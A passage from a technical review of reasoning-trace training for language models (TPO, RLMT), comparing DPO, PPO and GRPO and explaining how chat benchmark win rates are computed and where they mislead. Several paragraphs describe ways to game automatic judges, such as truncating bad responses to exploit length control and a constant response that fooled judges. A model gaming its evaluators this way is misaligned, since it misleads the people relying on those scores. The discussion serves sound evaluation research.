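The new term is the supervised training loss on the chosen trace and response, divided by their combined length. It depends only on the chosen output, so the model can't reduce it by making the rejected output less likely. The researchers set λ to 1 and β to 0.1 on GSM8K.

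For a chosen output of 500 tokens, the supervised term raises the log-probability of each token with a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The DPO term's weight in the worked example is 0.027, more than ten times as large, but it shrinks as the margin grows and falls to about 0.002 by a scaled margin of 4. The supervised term's weight stays constant, so it can keep raising the log-probability of the chosen output when the DPO term has little remaining effect on the pair.

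On GSM8K, the probability of the chosen solutions fell during standard DPO and rose with the added term, while the margin over the rejected solutions grew in both cases. This fits the 11-point accuracy advantage from the added term after one round. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions before standard DPO, instead of adding the term, gave an accuracy of 60.3%, slightly lower than standard DPO alone. Supervised training alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the chosen ones.

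Wu and colleagues report that adding the same term to the loss made no noticeable difference for TPO. In their test with the Self-Taught Evaluator and synthetic prompts, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after one round was 31.6% with the term and 32.0% without it.

The type of task may explain the contrast. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so if training lowers the probability of a correct solution, a wrong one can easily become more likely. When the request is for a poem, many responses are acceptable, and the probability lost by the chosen poem may well go to another that is just as good. TPO's outputs are also several hundred tokens long, which weakens the added term because it is divided by length. The comparison covers only one round with one judge, though, and TPO's advantage over direct responses appeared only in later rounds, so the term could still matter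 over longer training.

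## Repeated training rounds and fully online reinforcement learning

After a single round of DPO, the preference pairs are out of date, because they compare traces and responses from the starting model and training changes what the model writes. This matters especially for TPO, whose starting model uses its traces badly. The first pairs can teach the model to favour its better attempts, but they contain few examples of the traces it will write after training.

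In the idealised algebra of the previous section, extra rounds would be unnecessary. Suppose each round uses the model it starts from as the reference policy. Each round then multiplies the probability of an output by exp(r/β) and rescales, so after k rounds

$$\pi_k(z, y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(z, y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(k\, r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

One round with β divided by k would give the same policy as k rounds. In the earlier example of a plan and a vague trace, four rounds, or one round with a quarter of the β, would raise the share of good responses from 60% to 99%.

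In practice, training uses only outputs that the model has sampled. If a useful kind of trace has a probability of 1 in 1,000, eight samples will include it for fewer than 1% of prompts. If one round of training makes it 20 times as likely, eight new samples will include it for about 15% of prompts. Lowering β can't increase this share, because it doesn't add new traces to the data.

### TPO's four rounds

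Each round of TPO uses 5,000 new prompts and 10 epochs of training, and the next round starts from the checkpoint that did best in validation. Wu and colleagues run up to four rounds and discard the old pairs each time because they assume earlier outputs are worse.

The table shows the win rates for the default setup, which uses UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM as the judge and the specific thought prompt. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, and round 0 is the model before training.

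| Round | AlpacaEval, direct | AlpacaEval, TPO | Difference | Arena-Hard, direct | Arena-Hard, TPO | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 24.9 | 16.4 | −8.5 | 20.6 | 12.4 | −8.2 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 31.0 | −6.6 | 29.9 | 26.6 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 44.9 | +3.8 | 33.0 | 33.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 52.5 | +7.3 | 31.7 | 33.7 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.8 | +2.4 | 32.2 | 37.3 | +5.1 |

TPO trails the direct-response baseline in round 1 and overtakes it in round 2, so stopping after one round would have made traces look harmful. Its lead on AlpacaEval falls from 7.3 points in round 3 to 2.4 in round 4, while its lead on Arena-Hard grows, so the results don't show whether a fifth round would help. The paper's headline advantage of 4.1 points on AlpacaEval compares each method's best round, which is round 3 for TPO and round 4 for the baseline.

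The generic thought prompt gave a steadier but smaller lead on AlpacaEval, between 1.8 and 1.9 points in each of the last three rounds.

More rounds can also lower scores. With the Self-Taught Evaluator as the judge, TPO's Arena-Hard score fell after round 2. Over the same rounds, the direct-response baseline with that judge rose from 32.5 to 33.2, so the judge alone can't explain the drop. Something about training the traces with this judge lowered the Arena-Hard score, although the same TPO model gained more than six points on AlpacaEval between rounds 2 and 4.

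### When reward alone favours thinking

A trace earns no reward of its own. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask when training on reward will still lead a model to think. They treat thinking as an action in a decision process. For a language model, the environment state s is the prompt and the response so far, and the thought state τ is the trace so far. At each step, the model can take an ordinary action, which extends the response and may earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only τ. Each step of delay multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

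Their first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. If it took k thought actions to reach the thought state τ′ before acting, its expected reward would be $\gamma^k v(s, \tau')$. It could avoid the delay by immediately taking the action it would have taken from τ′.

Thinking can still help a policy that isn't optimal. Let $v_\pi(s, \tau)$ be the expected reward from continuing with the current policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse one step of policy improvement, which switches to the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the model follows its old policy afterwards. If the old policy would have acted at once, the improved policy chooses a thought leading to τ′ only if

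$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s, \tau') > v_\pi(s, \tau)$$

In other words, the starting policy must already do better after the thought than without it, by enough to make up for the delay.

To check whether language models meet this condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written out after the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 5.1% to 96.1% with the partial sums, and every other model also improved. The test shows that a correct thought helps these models, but it didn't measure how often they would write one, because the researchers supplied the partial sums.

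On chat, TPO's starting model fails the condition on average, since it does worse with a thought prompt. If traces were optional, training on reward would probably lead the model to skip them. TPO prevents this by asking for a trace in every output and rejecting outputs that lack the marker. DPO then compares only outputs that contain traces, and the model has several rounds to learn to use them. The condition also applies to individual thoughts, so some traces may have helped from the start even though the average trace did not.

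The warm start used by Bhaskar and colleagues avoided the problem in another way, by putting the models with traces slightly ahead before reward training began.

The result about optimal policies doesn't imply that traces will disappear with enough training. It assumes that the model can represent the best action in every situation without thinking, which a transformer of fixed depth can't do for some problems. It also assumes a discount factor γ below 1. Neither TPO nor RLMT reduces a response's reward because its trace is long, and if γ is 1, a policy can think and still be optimal.

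### How PPO and GRPO work

Online reinforcement learning samples new outputs much more often than TPO, before every update or every few updates, so the model always learns from text that it might write now. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both raise the probability of tokens that led to a better score than expected and lower the probability of those that led to a worse one. Both weight each token by its advantage, A. They differ in how they estimate the expected score.

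PPO can learn from a single output per prompt. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from the text so far. If the predicted score of a poem rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after an idea in the trace, PPO can give that idea a positive weight even if the poem turns out badly. A single DPO pair can't provide this kind of credit assignment, which is only as accurate as the critic's predictions.

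GRPO has no critic. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each score $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Every token in an output gets the same weight, whether it belongs to the trace or the response. The four candidates in the earlier length-control example scored 0.70, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.56, so their weights would be 0.69, 1.24, −0.69 and −1.24. DPO would use only the second and fourth candidates.

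Both algorithms limit how far the model moves on one batch of samples. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε set to 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%. A KL penalty usually also keeps the model close to the reference policy.

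Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the division in GRPO's formula can give too much weight to groups whose scores barely differ, especially when scores are continuous, as a reward model's are. Some versions of GRPO omit the division, including the one Bhaskar and colleagues describe. Wei, Pu and colleagues also compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few outputs, because its critic reduces noise. GRPO caught up with larger batches, because averaging over more outputs also reduces noise but can't correct a critic's systematic errors. On mathematics, GRPO matched or overtook PPO at batches of 256 to about 1,000 outputs, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. Bhaskar and colleagues used 512 outputs per step (eight for each of 64 prompts), which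 is within that range, although Wei, Pu and colleagues didn't test chat.

### DPO and online training with traces

The table gives Bhaskar and colleagues' chat averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained with each of the three algorithms after the warm start.

| Training | With traces | Without traces | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warm start only | 19.4 | 18.5 | 0.9 |
| DPO | 30.1 | 26.1 | 4.0 |
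| PPO | 42.7 | 37.4 | 5.3 |
| GRPO | 44.0 | 35.8 | 8.2 |

Switching from DPO to GRPO added 13.9 points to the model with traces, more than adding traces did under any of the algorithms. With traces, GRPO also scored highest and DPO lowest for the other three warm-started models, where GRPO beat DPO by 9.0 to 13.7 points.

This comparison of DPO with PPO and GRPO changes more than the algorithm. Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO "on-policy", but they sampled all its pairs once, from the initial model, while PPO and GRPO kept sampling from the model as it improved. Other differences were small, at least for the instruction-tuned models. DPO and GRPO used the same prompts, judge and learning rate, and each used about 60,000 sampled outputs and roughly 120 updates. GRPO's advantage could therefore come from fresh samples, from using all eight outputs in a group, or from the different loss.

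TPO also uses DPO but samples again in each round, so it helps separate these explanations. The table adds DPO and PPO to the earlier comparison of TPO with RLMT on Llama-3.1-8B. All the models in the table write traces.

| Training | Chat average after warm start | Chat average from base model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11.5 | −28.7 |
| DPO, sampled once | 21.7 | −21.1 |
| TPO | 27.0 | −4.6 |
| PPO | 25.2 | 13.4 |
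| GRPO (main RLMT method) | 35.4 | 15.6 |

GRPO beat TPO by 8.4 points after the warm start and by 20.2 points when training started from the base model. TPO beat DPO with a single set of samples by 5.3 and 16.5 points in the same two settings, which fits the idea that fresh samples matter. They seem to matter most when the starting model is poor. But PPO also samples throughout training, and it scored slightly lower than TPO after the warm start.

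The same researchers ran both methods and had more reason to tune their own well. They don't state how many rounds their TPO run used or which judge, and either could change the result considerably. Wu and colleagues designed TPO for instruction-tuned models, so the base-model test is outside its intended use. The 8.4-point gap is more relevant, but it still needs an independent comparison with matched judges and tuning.

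### How often to take new samples

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests fresh sampling more cleanly. Four of the six TPO researchers also worked on this study. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a separate reasoning trace, 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B. As in TPO, the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a preference pair.

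The researchers varied how often the model that wrote the samples received the latest weights. Offline DPO never refreshed this model, semi-online DPO refreshed it every 5 or 10 updates, and online DPO refreshed it after every update. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
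|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on three of the four measures, and both were far ahead of offline DPO. Sampling every 10 updates was almost as good as sampling after every update, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. So much of GRPO's lead over DPO in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments probably came from stale pairs, not from the DPO loss.

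The offline run may have done worse partly because it trained on fewer different responses, as well as because those responses were less recent. Training lasted up to 1,500 updates of 32 examples each, or about 48 passes through the 1,000 prompts. The online runs used new responses on every pass, while the offline run reused the same ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether DPO performs worse because it uses only two responses. On mathematics problems, pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one and averaging the losses barely changed performance. If the same holds for chat, GRPO's use of all eight outputs wouldn't explain much of its advantage over DPO.

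TPO refreshes its samples only three times after the first round, so it is much closer to offline training than any of the semi-online runs. More frequent sampling might improve it, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't train reasoning traces, which add another source of noise. The best interval also depends on the settings. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable in the chat experiments, but on mathematics it worked as well as online training.

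In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) offer another explanation for why repeated rounds help. Standard offline DPO learns directly from a fixed set of labelled pairs, while iterative DPO first trains a separate preference model on those pairs and uses it to label new responses. In their experiments with small Pythia models, the separate model judged new responses more accurately than the preferences implied by a DPO-trained policy. Offline DPO with this model's estimated probabilities as softer labels performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time.

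That explanation can't account for TPO's improvement between rounds, because TPO uses a separate judge from the first round onwards. But it does suggest an easy change to the method: DPO could factor in the strength of the judge's preference for the chosen output, so that near-ties count for less.

Offline DPO can sometimes compete with online reinforcement learning. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that check code, sampled 100 outputs per prompt in advance and found that DPO rivalled online GRPO at larger model sizes. That many samples may already include enough good and bad reasoning to learn from. But in that study a program could check which outputs were correct, whereas a judge model choosing the best of 100 essays would have many chances to pick one it overrates.

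GRPO can also work in a few large rounds. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained models with 4,096 updates but only four sampling stages, whereas the standard version needed 1,024 sampling stages. Reusing old samples for that long did not work on its own. The usual clipping removed most of the learning signal, and looser clipping eventually led training to collapse. The collapse came from low-scoring outputs that the model had become very unlikely to write, so the researchers stopped training on those. Their version matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on mathematics for four of five models and trained 1.53 times as fast on average.

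### The cost of each method

Sampling often takes more time than the updates. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) found that, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating a batch of outputs took substantially longer than computing the gradient for a batch of the same size. During generation, the model's weights must be read again for each new token, while training can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. Reasoning traces add to this time because the model must also generate them one token at a time.

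PPO also needs the most memory. According to *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), it typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. GRPO removes the critic. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy during an update, because the outputs have already been judged. *Aletheia* also avoided keeping the reference policy in memory by computing its probabilities in advance. DPO processes two outputs per prompt in an update, while GRPO usually processes the whole group.

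TPO still requires a lot of computation overall, despite these savings. Four rounds require 160,000 sampled outputs, compared with about 60,000 for one of Bhaskar and colleagues' GRPO runs. TPO also trains for ten epochs on up to 5,000 pairs in each round, so it processes as many as 400,000 outputs during its updates, counting repeats, while the GRPO run processes each of its outputs about once. These counts give only a rough idea of the computation because the outputs differ in length.

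TPO's main practical advantage is that sampling, judging and training can happen one after another, so a small team can run each stage on the same machines with ordinary software. Online training has to send new weights to the sampling model repeatedly, and Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs for training and another eight for generation. Semi-online DPO keeps part of TPO's advantage because it can generate and score all the responses for the next few updates in parallel.

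## How win rates are computed and how far they can be trusted

Most of the evidence about trained traces comes from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench. On each, a judge model compares the trained model's responses, with the traces removed, to those of fixed opponents. Scoring details matter because the leads are small. TPO beat its direct-response baseline by 4.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

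### AlpacaEval 2

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts chosen to represent requests to the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The tested model's responses are compared with a fixed baseline set from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, receives both responses to a prompt in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's response is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100. The baseline would score 50% against itself.

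Writing more is an easy way to raise the raw win rate. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. They therefore fit a regression that estimates how much of a model's result comes from length. Let m be the tested model, b the opponent and $\Delta_x$ the length of m's response to prompt x minus the length of b's. The regression predicts

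$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms measure each model's general strength, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on model $m$. The term $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the opponent, and the ψ terms allow models to differ in how much this difficulty affects them. The tanh function flattens out, so a response that is already much longer than the opponent's gains little from further length.

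To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions:

$$\text{LC}(m) = \frac{100}{805} \sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose that, for one prompt, the strength and difficulty terms add up to 0.3, $\phi_m$ is 0.8 and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The regression then predicts a 71% chance of winning, compared with 57% without the length term.

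With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions to be concise or detailed. The prompt difficulties come from a fit to all the models on the leaderboard, and the other coefficients from a separate fit for each tested model, so adding a model doesn't change older scores.

Someone can exploit the adjustment itself by cutting a model's bad responses to a few characters. The regression then attributes their poor results to their length and predicts that the model would do well at normal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

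The regression also can't separate padding from useful detail. If a plan leads a model to cover more of what the user asked for, the model's longer responses may really be better, and length control can remove part of that improvement.

### Arena-Hard

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built version 0.1 of Arena-Hard from 200,000 requests to Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. The researchers grouped the requests into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each request had, such as specificity, creativity and a need for expert knowledge. They kept requests with at least six, dropped topics with a low average count, and drew two requests from each of 250 topics.

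The opponent on these 500 prompts is an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two models' responses on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It judges each pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 verdicts. A Bradley–Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate against the opponent, with heavy losses counting more than narrow ones.

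Version 2 adds 250 creative-writing prompts, which makes it more relevant to open-ended tasks, and a control for style. Li and colleagues had already worked out such a control for version 0.1. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_j w_j f_j\Big), \qquad f_j = \frac{s_{j,A} - s_{j,B}}{s_{j,A} + s_{j,B}}$$

Here $s_{j,A}$ is the amount of style feature j in response A, and $w_j$ is the feature's estimated effect on the judge. The features are length in tokens and the density of headings, bold text and lists. The researchers rescale each $f_j$ before the fit. Unlike AlpacaEval's length term, $f_j$ depends on the relative difference between the two responses. Comparing a 40-token response with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives 0.02.

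Without style control, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 44.5 on Arena-Hard by default and 53.5 when told to explain in as much detail as possible. With style control, the scores were 41.7 and 39.8, so the instruction no longer helped.

### WildBench

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information and more than 57% of Arena-Hard's are about coding and debugging. It introduces a benchmark with a more even mix of 1,024 tasks, taken from real users' conversations with chatbots. Some tasks include several earlier turns of the conversation. Three language models rated the difficulty of each candidate task, and the researchers removed those that all three rated as easy. People then reviewed the rest.

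Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, drafted with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and checked by the researchers. One user wants a poetic essay about the G20 summit, with more than 1,200 words and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for this task includes the word count, the poetic language and the historical references. The judge works through the checklist before comparing two responses, and its verdict earns the tested model one of five rewards:

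| Verdict on the tested model's response | Reward |
|---|---:|
| Much better | +1 |
| Slightly better | +0.5 |
| Tie | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 |
| Much worse | −1 |

The final score is the model's average reward against three opponents of different strengths (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat), multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the model did about as well as the opponents on average. The score combines how often a model wins with how clearly it wins, so a model that is much better on 60% of comparisons and much worse on 40% scores 20, as does one that is slightly better on 70% and slightly worse on 30%.

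WildBench can also correct for length by turning a slight win into a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters. A limit of 500 characters gave the best agreement with human votes. Big wins count in full regardless of length.

The benchmarks can rank the same models differently. On AlpacaEval with length control, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with the preference method SimPO scored 44.7%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.4%. On WildBench, the larger model led by 21 to 14. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its prompt for the judge.

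TPO's results also differ between benchmarks. Its 8-billion-parameter model ranked third on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in September 2024, 18 points above Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, it scored 37.3%, below Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 46.6%. The leaderboard position is therefore weak evidence that the small model had improved in general.

### Sampling error

A different set of 805 prompts would give a somewhat different win rate. If every verdict is simply a win or a loss, a win rate p on n prompts has a standard error of

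$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. TPO's 52.5% on 805 AlpacaEval prompts is therefore uncertain by about 3.4 points either way, and its 37.3% on 500 Arena-Hard prompts by about 4.2 points. These are rough estimates, because the AlpacaEval figure also depends on the length regression and Arena-Hard uses two graded verdicts per prompt.

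If the results of TPO and its baseline were independent, the difference between them would be less certain than either score. The interval would be ±4.9 points around TPO's 4.1-point lead on AlpacaEval and ±5.9 points around its 4.3-point lead on Arena-Hard, so both intervals would include zero.

But the two models answer the same prompts and face the same opposing responses. If the opponent wrote a poor response to some request, both models will probably beat it. Subtracting one score from the other removes this shared luck. If both scores have standard error s and their results correlate by r across prompts, the difference has a standard error of

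$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the AlpacaEval lead would be uncertain by 3.4 points, so its interval would exclude zero. By this estimate, the AlpacaEval lead is statistically significant if the correlation is above about 0.3, and the Arena-Hard lead is significant if it is above about 0.5. Correlations of that size are plausible, but calculating them requires the verdicts on each prompt, not just the two overall win rates.

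A judge can also compare the two models' responses directly, without a third model as the opponent. *Thinking LLMs* includes such a comparison, with 200 prompts in each of 20 categories. A win rate near 50% on 200 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Even if the models were equally good, roughly one of the 20 win rates would differ from 50% by more than that through chance alone.

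Graded verdicts usually reduce the error. If the judge gave AlpacaEval responses probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often, instead of 0 and 1, the uncertainty on 805 prompts would fall from 3.5 points to 2.1. How much this helps depends on the judge. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge and reported a raw win rate of 16.77% for a DPO model, with a standard error of 1.32 points. The formula for plain wins and losses gives the same standard error, so almost all of the judge's verdicts must have been close to 0 or 1.

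On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues estimated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the comparisons. For models that scored between 36% and 38%, the intervals extended about 2 to 3 percentage points either way, less than the 4.2 points given by the simple estimate.

All these intervals apply to particular trained models and exclude variation between training runs, so repeating TPO with a different random seed could change its lead by more than the intervals indicate. Reporting each method's best round also favours lucky scores, although the best round was picked from four for both TPO and its baseline.

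### Scores from different judges

The two main studies used different judges. Wu and colleagues used gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, for both benchmarks. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4o for AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 for version 2 of Arena-Hard. TPO's 37.3% on Arena-Hard and the 15.9% that RLMT reached with Llama-3.1-8B therefore come from different prompts, opponents and judges, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

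Changing the judge alone can have a large effect on the measured gain. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, the AlpacaEval gain from online DPO was almost twice as large with GPT-4 as the judge as with GPT-4o.

A lead of a given number of points can reflect different gaps in strength, depending on how high the scores are. TPO's 52.5% and the baseline's 48.4% differ by about 0.16 in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures strength. If a harsher judge or a stronger opponent reduced the baseline's score to 10%, TPO would score about 11.6% with the same difference in strength. Its lead would shrink from 4.1 points to 1.6, even though neither model had changed.

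Smaller differences arise between papers that use the same benchmark. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 22.9% in the table by Lin and colleagues, 24.9% in *Thinking LLMs* and 26.0% in *SimPO* (2024). Different sampling settings could explain this range, which is almost as large as TPO's lead.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

OpenAI has retired gpt-4-1106-preview, so researchers can no longer repeat TPO's evaluation exactly. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) ran into this problem with Arena-Hard. To see how a newer judge would rate existing models, it used GPT-4.1 to re-evaluate models released with *SimPO*, none of which writes a reasoning trace. *SimPO* made these models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chat data and then training it further with DPO, SimPO or one of six other preference-training methods.

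All eight preference-trained models scored below the supervised model they started from. The same happened on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard version 2, where each model's answers are compared with those of OpenAI's o3-mini. Qu and colleagues concluded that results with the new judge may not be comparable with older results, and left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues had already tested released *SimPO* models on version 0.1 with GPT-4.1, and their results suggest the opposite. The table includes CPO, one of the six other methods.

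| Model | v0.1, original judge (*SimPO*) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (Pang, Zhu and colleagues) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (Qu and colleagues) | v2 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 (Qu and colleagues) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised training only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 7.4 |

Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because the intervals that Qu and colleagues report for version 0.1 extend only about 2 points either way. The change of judge can't fully explain it either, since both 2026 evaluations used GPT-4.1. Their scores for the DPO and SimPO models are fairly close, but they differ most on the supervised model, which scored 3.9 in one and 26.4 in the other. This suggests that the two teams ran that model differently, perhaps with a different prompt format, sampling settings or checkpoint. The published scores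 don't show which of these, if any, caused the gap.

The reversal doesn't extend to the other benchmarks that Qu and colleagues used. In their main comparison with Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was 6.8% after supervised training, 19.2% after DPO and 19.7% after SimPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the corresponding scores were 6.3, 6.6 and 6.9. Preference training didn't always help, though, as ORPO scored below the supervised model on both benchmarks and SLiC-HF did so on MT-Bench.

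The re-evaluation shows that a gap much larger than TPO's can reverse when another team repeats the evaluation, but it isn't direct evidence against TPO or RLMT because the models it tested write no traces. A good check on TPO would be to sample new responses from the trained model and its baseline with identical settings, and have several current judges compare them.

### Which biases a matched baseline cancels

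Biases in the evaluation matter less to the comparison between TPO and its matched baseline if they affect both models equally. Order bias mostly cancels out because Arena-Hard judges each pair of answers in both orders and AlpacaEval randomises the order, though randomising still adds noise.

Favouritism towards the judge's own model family should also mostly cancel out. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's rankings with human votes and found that it placed OpenAI's models 0.6 places too high on average and Anthropic's 0.8 places too low. Dubois and colleagues found clearer favouritism in Mistral Large, whose AlpacaEval win rate was 45.5% when it judged its own responses, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo judged them and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus did. Mistral Large still ranked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself.

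On AlpacaEval, TPO's evaluation judge compared Llama's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, so any favouritism towards GPT-4 Turbo would lower the scores of both TPO and its baseline. In the RLMT runs that used GPT-4.1-mini's examples for training, the judge was GPT-4.1, a closely related model. This may have raised the Arena-Hard scores of models both with and without traces, since they had learned from the same responses.

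Length and style biases don't cancel in the same way, because writing a trace can change the length and style of the response. A model that plans in bullet points may produce more lists and headings, and if the judge favours this formatting, planning will appear to have improved the content. AlpacaEval adjusts for length but not formatting, while Arena-Hard v0.1 by default adjusts for neither. *SimPO* notes that the CPO model scored higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard in one comparison, with responses about 50% longer on average, and suggests that the benchmark may favour length. A comparison of responses written with and without traces should therefore report the length and formatting of both, or use style control.

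A judge can also make mistakes unrelated to these familiar biases. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that a model giving the same irrelevant response to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. This shows that a very high win rate is possible without any useful content, even with length control. It isn't evidence that ordinary preference training produces such responses, because this one was designed to fool the judge.

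A matched baseline protects against such errors only if both models benefit from them equally. If one has learned more about what the judge overrates, its lead will include that advantage. The section on exploiting judges discusses whether traces make this kind of learning easier.

### Agreement with people

Researchers usually check a benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, up from 0.94 without length control. Across 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard correlation rose to 0.99 when they applied style control to both the benchmark and the human votes.

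For WildBench, Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 with human ratings among the top six models, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. WildBench's checklists seem to help a little, since removing them reduced the correlation from 0.925 to 0.905 on a related measure in which the judge scores each response separately.

These figures depend on the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with other judges on the same Arena-Hard prompts, the correlation with human rankings was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The high correlations from 2024 therefore may not apply to evaluations judged by GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

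A high correlation is also weak evidence that a benchmark can correctly rank two models of similar quality. Ranking a weak model below a strong one is much easier than ranking two versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model. Even among 20 well-known models, the confidence intervals overlapped for about 17% of pairs on AlpacaEval and 13% on Arena-Hard. TPO and its baseline are probably closer in quality than most of those pairs.

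Human votes also have weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because visitors may reward a response's surface features and miss factual errors. Chatbot Arena also measures overall preferences between models, so it can't show whether people notice the changes that a trace makes to an essay or a piece of advice. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this more directly by asking people to compare responses from models trained with and without traces, as described in the next section.

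## Whether training with traces beats training without them

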